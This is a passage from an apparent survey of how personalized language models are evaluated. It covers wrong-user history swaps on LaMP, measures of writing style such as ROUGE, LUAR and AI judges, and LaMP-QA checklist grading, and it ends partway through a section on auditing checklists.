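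Practice has since changed, though unevenly. In their introduction to a 2012 workshop on evaluation, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that rating error had been by far the dominant test, although researchers generally agreed that it was far from enough. They pointed out that users see lists of items, so a test should assess the choice of items rather than the predicted ratings behind it. Researchers now commonly score the top of a ranked list, measure variety and novelty as well as accuracy, and ask people what they think of the recommendations. Companies with enough users also run A/B tests. Some researchers have tried to improve the labels too. *Rate it again* (2009) proposes asking users to re-rate items and using the answers to reduce noise in the data. Many academic researchers still compete over small gains on recorded data, which are far easier to measure.

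By analogy, a large improvement on LaMP could well point to a method worth trying with real users, as the early Netflix algorithms were, while differences of a point or two between leading methods probably mean little. But Netflix could try a promising algorithm on the people whose ratings it had predicted and see whether they watched more. Researchers can't do this with LaMP, because its users are anonymous entries in old archives and there is no practical way to ask them whether they would have liked the model's version better. LaMP also has no repeated labels, so researchers can't use it to calculate how often a person would tag the same film or title the same paper differently a month later.

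## Replacing a user's history with someone else's

Researchers cannot contact LaMP's users, but anyone with the data can run a wrong-user control. This means keeping the trained model and the question fixed, replacing the user's history with another person's, and measuring how much the score falls.

A fall in score after the swap can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model has to assign a news category to a political reporter's article about public money for a stadium, and it does worse with a football writer's past articles than with the reporter's own. The football articles differ in both author and subject, so another political reporter's articles might have worked just as well as the reporter's own. The football articles may also have led the model to answer "sports" when it would have answered "politics" with no history. In that case the fall overstates how much the reporter's own history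 helped.

### Strangers who write about the same things

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, addressed both problems by making the stranger's history more and more like the user's own and by training a separate model without any history. Their main experiment uses an early LaMP task that the benchmark's organizers have since replaced with film tagging. The model reads a news article and picks one of 15 categories, and the history consists of six other articles from the same user. The test covers 1,605 articles and 323 users. Always choosing the most common category would be right 47.6 percent of the time.

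A small trained network condenses the six articles into eight vectors, or lists of numbers. These feed into Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters whose weights stay fixed. Romanova and colleagues trained this system three times on users' own histories, then changed only the history it received at test time.

The similar-user condition pairs users to make their histories as close in meaning as possible, according to a model that converts text into vectors. Average similarity is 0.900, compared with 0.834 for random pairs, where 1 is the maximum. A composite history combines six articles from other users that together resemble the user's own six, with a similarity of 0.948. A stricter composite also matches the news category of each article. In the labels-only condition, the model gets six category names and no article text. Masking hides the history from a model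 that trained with it, whereas the no-history baseline never had one.

| History given to the model | Accuracy (%) | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own articles | 79.4 | – |
| Composite, matched on text and category | 78.4 | 0.9 |
| Composite, matched on text | 78.2 | 1.2 |
| None, in training or at test | 77.1 | 2.3 |
| User's own category labels only | 76.7 | 2.7 |
| Similar user's articles | 75.8 | 3.6 |
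| Masked at test only | 74.5 | 4.8 |
| Random user's articles | 69.2 | 10.1 |
| Random user's category labels only | 68.0 | 11.4 |

The 10.1-point drop from the random swap is weaker evidence of personalization than it looks, because the model trained without any history is only 2.3 points worse than the one with the user's own. The wrong history causes the remaining 78 percent of the drop, leaving the model 7.9 points worse than the one trained without history.

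Masking the history at test time makes it look twice as valuable, at 4.8 points. A model trained with histories relies on them, so removing them disrupts the model as well as depriving it of information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same argument about deleting parts of a model's input. Without retraining, it is unclear whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the altered input differed from the training data.

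The 2.3-point gain is small but fairly consistent, ranging from 2.1 to 2.6 points across the three training runs. However, it comes from comparing separately trained models, and when Romanova and colleagues reran a simpler version with the same seed, its accuracy changed by a full point.

Most of the random-swap penalty seems to come from news categories. When histories were reduced to category labels alone, the user's own labels beat a random user's by 8.7 points, which is 86 percent of the gap between their full histories. That share is imprecise because the model had never seen labels alone in training, but a breakdown of the test articles also points to categories. The user's own history beat masking by 9.7 points when its six articles included one from the correct category, and was 0.7 points worse than masking when they didn't. For the 183 test articles whose correct category appeared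 in the similar user's history but not in the user's own, the similar user's history did better by 4.6 points.

The user's own history scores only 0.9 points higher than the composite matched on text and category. Resampling both training runs and users gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points for this advantage, while using the three runs alone gives −0.3 to 2.1. Even if the advantage is real, it needn't reflect preferences. Each composite draws on nearly six different people, so the user's own articles may fit together better. However, a looser composite with about the same similarity as the similar user's history also scored 75.8 percent, so it apparently made little difference whether the articles came from one stranger or several.

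Replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most about half a point, even when the new ones came from a random user. Replacing four random articles lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and replacing five lowered it by 6.9.

A task about topics was always going to show an effect of topic, and what journalists cover is a fact about them. Knowing who the user is clearly helps, since a rule that ignores the article and gives each user's most frequent category from the training data is right 67.5 percent of the time. But it helps because the users specialize, and as with researchers' fields in the citation task, we learn little from that about which response they would choose.

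### Familiar users and new ones

All 323 users in the main test also appear in the training data. The model could therefore use a history to identify the user, then draw on what it learned in training about that user's usual topics. To check this, Romanova and colleagues split the users in half, trained models on each half, and tested them on both. The figures below show how many more points the models scored with the user's own history than with each alternative, with 95 percent intervals.

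| Alternative | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite, matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite, matched on text and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| Masked at test only | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

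For new users, a random swap still lowers the score by 7.9 points, although their own histories may not be helping at all. Using those histories scores only 0.8 points higher than masking them, and masking overstated the value of history in the main experiment. A developer who ran only the random swap could easily mistake the 7.9-point drop for a large benefit from history.

The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's is smaller for new users than for familiar ones, but the two intervals overlap, and each of these models was trained on only half the users. Another experiment gives the name-tag explanation more support. Romanova and colleagues trained the system with every user's history replaced by a similar user's, and it reached 78.9 percent accuracy, close to the 79.4 percent of the system trained on the right histories. When it was then given the users' own histories,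 its accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. Each user had the same replacement history throughout, so that history could identify the user as well as the real one could. But the system may instead have learned what the articles in each replacement history were about, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, describe the same difficulty with recommender systems. If researchers swap users during training, the model adapts and the swap doesn't affect the results, so they have to swap users after training. Even then, a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that personalization helps. On a short-video dataset, they tested a method that learns how much weight to give each kind of content, such as music or tags, for each user. Exchanging these weights between users lowered ranking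 accuracy by 4.64 points, but even with each user's own weights, the method scored 0.69 points lower than giving everybody the same weights.

This happened because the method computed the weights from the same user description that drives the rest of the recommender, so a swap created a mismatch between the two parts. When Zheng and colleagues computed the weights from a separate description, the penalty almost disappeared. To check that their tests could detect real preferences, they also planted artificial ones in the data, and the tests detected them. They conclude that a wrong-user control is necessary but not sufficient, and that a personalized method should also have to beat the best version that treats all users alike.

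### Film tags and four other tasks

LaMP's current film-tagging task shows even less sign of a personal effect. Romanova and colleagues ran a small pilot with 692 test items from new users. Accuracy was 50.0 percent with the user's own history, 50.1 with a similar user's, 50.3 with a composite and 49.6 with a random user's. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is about five films. Masking the history lowered accuracy to 45.1 percent, so the model did better with a history than without one, but it hardly mattered whose history it was. The pilot used a single training run. It also had no baseline trained without histories, so part of the 4.9-point drop probably comes, again, from disrupting a model trained to expect a history.

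On four other LaMP tasks, swapping in a random user's history made almost no difference:

| Task and measure | Own history | Masked at test | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| Product ratings, error in stars (lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.501 |

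These differences are about as large as those between training runs. The original LaMP experiments found a large benefit from the author's own papers in the citation task, so these results don't show that the tasks contain nothing personal. Romanova and colleagues' system may lose useful details when it condenses a history into eight vectors, or it may need different training. A wrong-user control can show little difference either because the task doesn't require a history or because the model can't use one.

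They also gave the language model the histories as ordinary text, without any training. On ratings and paper titles, even the user's own history made the results worse, mostly because the model stopped answering in the right format. On news categories the main pattern held, with 66.2 percent for the user's own history, 63.9 for a similar user's, 60.7 for none and 58.3 for a random user's. The finding about news therefore doesn't depend on the compression.

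### Gains for individual users

An average can hide large differences between users, so the benefit can also be calculated for each user separately. In the main news experiment, the 10 percent of users with the largest effects accounted for 51 percent of the total effect of the random swap. On this measure, personalization appears to matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

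But each user has only about five test articles. Suppose the right history raises everyone's chance of a correct answer from 70 to 80 percent. If the answers are independent, the measured gain for one user has a standard deviation of

√( (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 5 ) ≈ 0.27

or 27 points, far more than the true gain of 10. Some users will seem to gain 40 points and others to lose 20, even though all of them benefit equally. Reducing the noise to 5 points would take about 150 articles per user. The real noise may be somewhat smaller, because the model answers the same articles under both conditions.

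Romanova and colleagues tested this by simulation, and the apparent concentration is about what noise alone would produce. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every user has the same effect and approaches 1 when a few users have nearly all of it. The observed value was 0.761. It was 0.758 when they redrew the results at random from the whole pool, keeping each user's number of articles but removing any real differences between users, and 0.791 with no systematic effect of the swap at all.

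Some real differences between users may remain. The gains varied slightly more across users than in the simulation (a standard deviation of 0.323 versus 0.294). The same was true in all six runs across two model sizes, though the difference was significant in only three. Five articles per user are too few to tell which users benefit.

### Studies that found a larger personal effect

Two years earlier, *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that personal information matters more than similar content. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-base, the small model used in the original LaMP experiments, on six LaMP tasks and tested it on new users. They gave the model one history entry, chosen at random or by relevance to the question, from either the user or other people. Relevant entries from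 other people improved results on film tagging and paper titles, but on the other four tasks the model did worse with them than with no history. The user's own relevant entries helped on almost every task.

This design's strengths are that it covers new users and includes a model trained without history. Its weakness is that the other people's entries often didn't match the question closely. Wu and colleagues drew a random pool from all users, made it as large as an average history (about 90 papers in the citation task), and then picked the most relevant entry. A researcher's own 90 papers will usually include one close to the paper in question, but 90 drawn at random from all users often won't. Their experiment shows that a loosely related entry from a stranger is a poor substitute for the user's own, which is compatible with Romanova and colleagues' finding that a closely matched history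 is a good substitute.

Both studies also found that much of the benefit of a user's history comes from the outputs in it. Wu and colleagues separated past inputs, such as film descriptions, from past outputs, such as tags. Keeping only the outputs worked about as well as keeping full entries for headlines, and better for film tags and paper titles. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of personalization, whereas Romanova and colleagues interpret the effect of labels in their task as evidence that topic matters. For film tags both may be right, since a list of someone's past tags shows which films they watch as well as how they like to describe them.

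*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) uses labels closer to preference than most of LaMP's. They come from the Reddit forum Change My View, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The model has to pick the reply that earned the delta. The delta records the poster's own reaction to a reply, though being persuaded by a reply isn't the same as liking it. The test set has 133 posts by 41 people. Each person gets a short text profile and a small set of extra model weights trained on their earlier activity.

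Zhang and colleagues then swapped both the profiles and the weights between users. Every swap lowered the score, and the score fell most when the profile came from the most similar user. The pattern on news categories was the reverse. Their explanation is that two people may post about the same things but find different arguments convincing, so the model confidently applies the wrong person's preferences. A very different person's weights have little bearing on the post, so the model relies on general knowledge instead.

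If that explanation is right, these swaps are better evidence of a learned preference than anything in the news experiment, because matching the topic didn't restore the score. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and with 41 people the pattern could partly be chance. The lowest score may also reflect harm from the wrong profile more than benefit from the right one. Comparing it with the no-history baseline can't settle this, because they had removed the posts that two of the tested models often got right without a history, which lowers those models' baseline scores. The system beat the baseline even with a dissimilar user's profile, so part of its gain doesn't depend on the particular user.

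*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful matching of single history entries. Its system chooses which of a user's past records to show a model and when to stop. To check that the chosen records were personal, the researchers replaced them with other users' records, matched on subject, relevance to the question, length and, where possible, date. They combined the scores on six LaMP tasks into an index set to 100 for the user's own records. The index fell to 99.1 with matched records from others, 98.5 with random ones, and 98.0 when they swapped the whole profile.

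The index doesn't start from a meaningful zero, so a loss of 0.9 points out of 100 is more informative when compared with the loss from random records. Matched records lowered the score by 0.9 points and random ones by 1.5, so about 60 percent of the random-swap penalty remained with matched records. Liu and colleagues also measured how much the records raised the probability that the model assigned to the recorded answer, compared with no history. The gain was 0.041 per token (a word or part of a word) with the user's own records, 0.024 with matched ones and 0.012 with random ones, so again about 60 percent of the penalty remained. In the news experiment, by contrast, 36 percent remained with the similar user's history and only 9 percent with the strictest composite.

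Part of the difference comes from what each team matched. Liu and colleagues matched the situation but not what the user did in it, so films with the same description could carry different tags. Romanova and colleagues' strictest composite also matched the labels. Matching labels mainly removes differences in topic for news, but for film tags it would also remove the user's own habits and could therefore hide a real personal effect.

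Liu and colleagues' figures may also make their system look better than it is, because the check used records the system chose, and it had learned to choose records that were more useful than matched records from strangers. On the other hand, the check left out the 12.5 percent of selected records that had no adequate set of matches, and these may have been the most distinctive. Liu and colleagues say that the replacements measure an effect on the model and don't support a causal claim about users.

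The studies are consistent with a personal signal among familiar users, for whom a system often does better with their own history than with a similar person's. Whether this extends to new users is less clear, since Wu and colleagues matched topics only loosely and Romanova and colleagues' interval includes zero. That interval also includes an advantage of up to 2.2 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

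The news result comes only from a retired task, with histories cut to six articles and language models of at most three billion parameters. Some LaMP users have hundreds of past items, and a larger model with the full history might detect preferences that this system missed. Romanova and colleagues also didn't train a separate no-history model for their test on new users, so even there the benefit of the right history remains uncertain.

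## Writing in a person's style: word overlap, AI judges and authorship tests

In the swap experiments, giving a model a stranger's history hardly changed its ROUGE scores on headlines and paper titles. One possible reason is that ROUGE is bad at detecting a writer's style. Many of the words a generated text shares with the user's own writing depend on the subject rather than the writer.

Suppose a user's review of a kettle reads "ok so the kettle boils fast but the lid sticks. not mad about it", and two models try to reproduce it:

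- Text A: "I must report that the kettle boils fast, but the lid sticks."
- Text B: "ok so it heats up in no time but the top jams. oh well"

Text B sounds much more like the user. ROUGE-1, in its usual form, is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the original + words in the generated text)

The original has 14 words. Text A has 12 words and shares 8 with the original, so it scores 16/26, or 0.62. Text B has 14 words but shares only 5 ("ok", "so", "it", "but" and "the"), so it scores 10/28, or 0.36. ROUGE-L, which also depends on word order, gives Text A 0.62 and Text B 0.29. The standard software also ignores capitals and punctuation, so matching the user's lower-case style doesn't affect the scores.

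### Longer texts

LaMP's writing tasks ask for a line or two. Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *LongLaMP*, extended the approach to emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, with the user's own text again as the target. They score with ROUGE and with METEOR, a similar measure that gives credit for synonyms. These are their results for Llama 2, without fine-tuning, on the user-based split:

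| Task | What the model receives | ROUGE-1, no history | ROUGE-1, with history | ROUGE-L, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Subject line and part of the email | 0.177 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| Abstracts | Title and keywords | 0.351 | 0.392 | 0.219 |
| Reviews | Product description, the user's rating and a summary of the user's experience | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.137 |
| Reddit posts | Summary of the post | 0.218 | 0.254 | 0.126 |

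Emails improve most, but probably not because the model has learned the sender's voice. The ROUGE-L score for emails is 86 percent of the ROUGE-1 score, compared with about half in the other three tasks, so most of the shared words come in the same order. This would happen if the model copied a signature or a quoted message from an earlier email.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't fully capture personalization, but defend them as a widely recognized way to compare models. Some later researchers have moved away from them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) uses LongLaMP's tasks but replaces ROUGE with a language model that evaluates the text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) studies how well models imitate 400 everyday writers and uses ROUGE only to check that the imitations cover the right content.

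The best evidence for word overlap comes from *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests how often each measure identifies which of two texts, of the same kind of writing, has the same author as a third. Versions of ROUGE were correct 64 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for two models designed to represent style and 81 percent for GPT-4.1. Authors return to the same subjects, so ROUGE may partly have been matching topics.

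A second test compared two generated texts that answered the same request, but only one came from a model that was given a sample of the author's writing. ROUGE identified that text 61 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 58 percent for the style models. GPT-4.1 identified it 68 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than two of the three versions of ROUGE. Word overlap therefore contains some information about the author, though the sample may have passed on the author's favourite subjects as well as the style.

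### Fifty bloggers and three measures

Another way to evaluate an imitation is to ask whether the user could have written it. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Yash Sawant compared three measures of this. The model Qwen 3 32B wrote 1,000 blog posts from neutral summaries of real posts by 50 bloggers, using five summaries per blogger and four methods.

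In the control condition, the model saw only the summary. The few-shot method added five of the blogger's posts. Profile extraction used a model to describe the blogger's style, then generated text from that description alone. The contrastive method supplied the blogger's posts, other people's posts, and statistics about the blogger's style.

The first measure was LUAR, a model that researchers trained on Reddit posts to represent texts by the same author as similar, whatever their topic. The second was an AI judge, GLM-4 32B, which listed five style traits for each blogger as yes-or-no questions and checked how many a text matched. In a separate step, the judge also decided whether the blogger could have written the text. The third measure compared how often texts use 60 common function words, such as "the" and "of". Sawant applied all of them to real posts as well:

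| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Share of traits matched | Judged to be the same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, summary only | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Few-shot | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Profile extraction | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
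| Real posts by another blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

All four methods failed on LUAR. Their texts were less similar to the blogger's posts than a different blogger's posts were, and the differences between methods were within the margin of error. Profile extraction had by far the highest trait score of the four methods. Its score of 0.542 was also higher than the 0.427 for the blogger's own posts, which shouldn't be possible if the score measures how much a text sounds like the blogger.

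Sawant attributes this to circularity, because the judge and the profile method both begin by having a language model list the most noticeable features of the blogger's posts. Suppose a blogger often trails off with an ellipsis, though not in every post. If both lists mention ellipses, the imitation will use them every time and match the trait more reliably than the real posts do, so the score measures how well the model followed its own style instructions.

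This is plausible, but the judge's trait lists were also unstable. When Sawant repeated the extraction for the same blogger, the average overlap between lists was 0.22, or about two of five traits. The profile can't have matched a fixed list closely, so its advantage may come from a conspicuous style that matches many lists. Having people write the traits would test the explanation directly. The judge was also poor at recognizing authors, since real posts by the right blogger matched only slightly more traits than another blogger's did (0.427 against 0.390).

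The wording of the prompt can distort such scores as much as the choice of measure. When Sawant prompted with the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, the judge attributed 50 percent of the control texts to the blogger, up from 22 percent. That is higher than any personalization method achieved with neutral summaries, and higher than the 30 percent for the blogger's own posts. A first sentence reveals vocabulary, punctuation and tone. LongLaMP's email task has a similar weakness, because the model receives part of the email it has to complete. The version without history also receives that part, so the comparison may understate how much the history helps.

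### Which measure to trust

Across the 1,000 generated texts, LUAR had a correlation of 0.013 with the trait score and 0.026 with function words, and the trait score had a correlation of 0.067 with function words. These correlations are so close to zero that the three can't all be good measures of the same thing. But they don't show which measure is right, or whether each captures a different part of style.

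The three measures may disagree less than they appear to. Unstable trait lists lower any correlation with the trait score. All 1,000 texts also came from one model and had similar LUAR scores on average, which leaves less variation for the other measures to match. On real posts, the right blogger averaged higher scores than another blogger on all three measures.

Sawant favours LUAR because it passed a validation test. LUAR rated two posts by the same blogger as more similar than two posts by different bloggers 76 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the time when it compared groups of five posts. But the test used only human posts. Language models have their own writing habits, so LUAR may give generated texts low scores mainly because a machine wrote them. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) uses style representations to detect machine-generated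 text.

Sawant has three replies. First, when LUAR compares generated texts with one another, it identifies which blogger a text imitates with 92 percent accuracy on the same kind of test. Second, its similarity scores vary by degree, with texts by Qwen scoring 0.918 against one another, 0.753 against texts by GLM-4, and less than 0.5 against real posts. Third, in a smaller check with GLM-4 as the writer, LUAR scores differed more between methods, ranging from 0.417 to 0.576.

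The first and third replies show that LUAR does more than detect machine text, but the second suggests that machine writing habits still affect the score. Texts by two different language models are more alike (0.753) than posts by two different people (0.626), as one would expect if the models share a style that people don't. The score for two human authors is therefore a doubtful minimum for generated text, because a model could move towards the user's style and still score below it.

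A fairer test compares each generated text with both the blogger it imitates and a different blogger. In *PersonalBench* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, the average similarity was 0.497 to the imitated blogger and 0.459 to the other. The texts were closer to the imitated blogger 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Control texts, written by a model that had seen none of the imitated blogger's posts, still scored 0.484 for similarity to that blogger. If the score for the other blogger is about the same for every method, more than half of the advantage appears without any personalization, probably because the summaries convey what the blogger usually writes about.

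Human ratings could help settle which measure is best, but Sawant's study has none. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected such ratings in ten languages for texts that models had rewritten in the style of a sample. None of 32 automatic measures correlated above 0.40 with the style ratings. Combining measures predicted the ratings much better than any single measure, which fits the idea that each captures a different part of style.

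### Other writers and newer models

Sawant's result covers 50 prolific bloggers writing in English and two mid-sized models, with no fine-tuning on the individual blogger. Blogs may be especially hard to imitate. Authorship tests that Wang and colleagues trained themselves attributed 95 to 97 percent of imitated news articles and emails to the right author, but only 17 to 21 percent of imitated blog posts. The high figures are weak evidence of imitation, because the models tested without any sample of the author's writing still reached 93 to 94 percent on news and about 85 percent on emails.

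Most newer models also do badly by LUAR. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. The scores are distances, so lower is better. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. Only Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.300, came closer to the reviewers than different people were to each other on average. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.377, and the other four models scored above 0.43.

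Gemini scored well on LUAR largely by copying. In each set of 200 reviews it wrote, about 700 sentences exactly matched the reviewer's earlier ones, compared with 58 matches between the reviewers' own texts. Explicitly telling it not to copy reduced the number only from 743 to 690. A model can therefore get a good LUAR score by reusing the user's sentences, a weakness LUAR shares with word overlap.

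### Whether users want their own style

Even a perfect measure of style would measure preference only if people wanted the model to write as they do. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write texts for which their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some alone, and for others they edited an AI draft until it sounded like them. The edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' own writing as measured by LUAR, but the participants felt these texts represented their style just as well as the ones they wrote alone. LUAR's scores had a correlation of only 0.244 with the participants' sense of how much a text sounded like them.

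The participants may have missed traces of AI style that their friends would notice, or LUAR may respond to features that participants don't care about. Editing the drafts may also have made the texts feel like their own. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would rather edit an AI draft in future when style matters, while 20 would rather write alone.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), about 1,500 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then received an AI version that they could edit. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent, with no preference in the rest. Most left the AI text unedited. ROUGE, using the writer's own paragraph as the reference, would give that paragraph a perfect score even when the writer preferred the AI version.

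Writers could prefer the AI version without liking everything about it. It made them seem more extreme to readers, which most writers said they didn't want. But when Röttger and colleagues selected AI versions that were closer to the writer's own paragraph in how strongly they came across, the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9 to 48.8 percent. This was probably because the selected versions also made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI text did.

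These opinions were written for strangers, with little at stake, and the selection was based on the strength of the opinion rather than the writer's voice. Someone writing wedding vows may care much more about sounding like themselves than someone arguing about tax, but a benchmark that uses the person's own text as the target treats both cases alike.

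## LaMP-QA: grading answers by what the asker said they needed

People who ask a question online rarely want the answer in their own writing style, so a question-answering benchmark needs a standard other than similarity to the user's writing. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) uses the asker's explanation of the question. Its questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of forums where each post has a short title, usually phrased as a question, and a longer explanation. The model sees the title and the asker's earlier posts, but not the explanation. An AI judge then checks how many of the explanation's points the model's answer covers.

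### One question from post to score

A parent posted a question titled "Introducing English to toddler later than planned. What's the right approach?" The parent explains that the family lives in an Indian city where most people speak English in public. The parents speak one language to their 21-month-old son, and his grandparents speak another. Daycare was supposed to introduce him to English, but it closed because of the pandemic. The parent now speaks English to him at the park, for two hours a day at most, and worries that he'll feel left out at playschool.

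Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, first decided whether knowing the asker could improve the answer, which removed questions with a single factual answer for everybody. It then checked that the explanation was detailed enough and listed the points an answer should address, each with a supporting quotation. For this post it listed seven:

1. The two languages spoken at home
2. The closed daycare and the lack of English so far
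3. The fear that the boy will feel left out
4. What the parent is already trying
5. Effective ways to introduce English
6. Whether 21 months is too late for a third language
7. How widely people speak English in their city

The judge, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. For a checklist of n items,

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (points for item i / 2)

Suppose a model is given only the title, and its answer recommends English songs and playgroups, states that it isn't too late, and briefly mentions that children catch up. The answer might get two points each for items 5 and 6 and one for item 3, for a total of 5 out of 14, or 0.36. If the parent had once posted about grandparents who speak another language, a model given that history could also get full marks for item 1 and score 0.50.

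The test set has 2,830 such questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question has just under five checklist items on average, and the askers average 112 to 159 earlier posts, depending on the area. A smaller model, Gemma 2, wrote the checklists for the other 24,333 questions, which are for training. These checklists are about 40 percent shorter than the test ones, but the explanations are only 14 to 22 percent shorter, so the number of needs on a checklist seems to depend partly on which model wrote it.

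Salemi and Zamani had annotators rate the checklists for 100 questions. The ratings averaged 4.9 out of 5, and the annotators agreed closely with each other. But the scale covered only how many of the needs in the asker's explanation appeared on the checklist, so trivial extra items wouldn't have lowered the rating.

In the second check, raters read 100 pairs of answers and chose the one that better addressed the asker's explanation. The answer they chose also got the higher checklist score 73 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when the judge gave a single overall score. This is decent evidence that the checklist score measures how well an answer covers the explanation. It is little evidence of which answer the asker would have chosen, because the raters weren't the askers. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that the original asker would be the most reliable judge, but consider it impractical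 and often impossible to involve them.

### What the history adds

The history in these experiments is the ten earlier posts most similar to the question. In the last column, a second model first predicts what the asker will want the answer to cover. Salemi and Zamani trained this model on the benchmark's checklists.

| Model | No history | Random user's history | Own history | Own history and trained planner |
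|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

Salemi and Zamani report that using the asker's history improves scores by up to 39 percent over using no history and up to 62 percent over using a random user's. Both figures compare Gemma with a trained planner to Gemma without one, so they include any gain from what the planner learned about checklists in general. With the history alone, Gemma improves by 22 percent and GPT-4o mini by less than 1 percent. On lifestyle questions, GPT-4o mini and Qwen score lower with the asker's history than without it.

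The wrong-user control has the same problem here as in the news experiment. GPT-4o mini scores 0.097 lower with a random user's posts than with the asker's, but 97 percent of that drop is harm from the wrong posts, since the model scores almost as well with no posts as with the asker's. For Gemma the share is only 39 percent, so its result is better evidence that the asker's own posts help. However, a random user will usually have written about other subjects, and another parent's posts might have helped with the toddler question as much as this parent's did.

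Salemi and Zamani also tested the version with the planner using zero to ten earlier posts, and scores improved as the number rose. This suggests that the planner uses the history. But if they used a planner trained on ten posts for every test, the score with zero posts would understate how well a planner trained without history could do.

### Needs and preferences

This design fixes several of LaMP's faults. The asker wrote the criteria before seeing any answer that might have swayed them, and an answer can meet the criteria in any wording. Each lost point can be traced to a sentence the asker wrote, whereas the AI judge in the blogger study made up its own list of style traits. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) gives LaMP-QA's explicit record of users' expectations as one reason to prefer it to LaMP and LongLaMP, which have only a single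 reference response.

Salemi and Zamani decided against using the one answer that each asker can mark as accepted on Stack Exchange, although it looks like a more direct record of preference. They reasoned that askers choose from the few answers other people posted, and might have preferred a different one.

However, the explanation mostly contains information needs, which an answer has to address to be useful to the asker, whereas a preference decides between answers that already address them. Suppose two answers fully cover the parent's seven items, one by summarizing research on multilingual children and the other by laying out a daily routine. Both score 1.0, even if the parent would much rather have the routine.

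The toddler checklist contains no preferences of this kind. Items 3, 5 and 6 would suit most parents who might have written that title, and the other four describe this family's circumstances. A model that uses earlier posts to account for those circumstances has personalized its answer in a way that helps the parent, but it has learned nothing about how the parent likes to be given advice.

Some items barely reflect the asker's circumstances. In the other example Salemi and Zamani print, a student asks "How narrow or broad should I look for undergraduate research?" One of the four items is the balance between breadth and depth, and another is relevance to undergraduates. Anyone could guess both from the title. The most personal detail in the post, an interest in inconsistent mathematics, appears only in the quotations and explanations attached to two items. GPT-4o mini scores 0.468 from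 titles alone, which is 88 percent of its best score with history and a planner, so a large part of the score rewards completeness.

Checklists also omit whatever the asker didn't write down. People who post on a forum seldom mention how long or blunt an answer should be, and they may not know what else they need. Salemi and Zamani recognize this, so they don't penalize an answer for missing unstated needs. They don't penalize extra material either, so a long answer that touches on everything can outscore a short one that the asker would prefer. This matters more now that researchers train models on these scores. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses LaMP-QA for all its experiments, and one of the methods it compares rewards the model partly for covering the checklist.

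### Auditing a checklist

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained*, propose a way to test a checklist item by item. They start from the set A* of all responses that would be acceptable for a given user and question. A checklist C defines a second set, Â(C), which contains the responses that satisfy every item. The two sets can differ in two ways:

false rejections = A* \ Â(C)

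false acceptances = Â(C) \ A*

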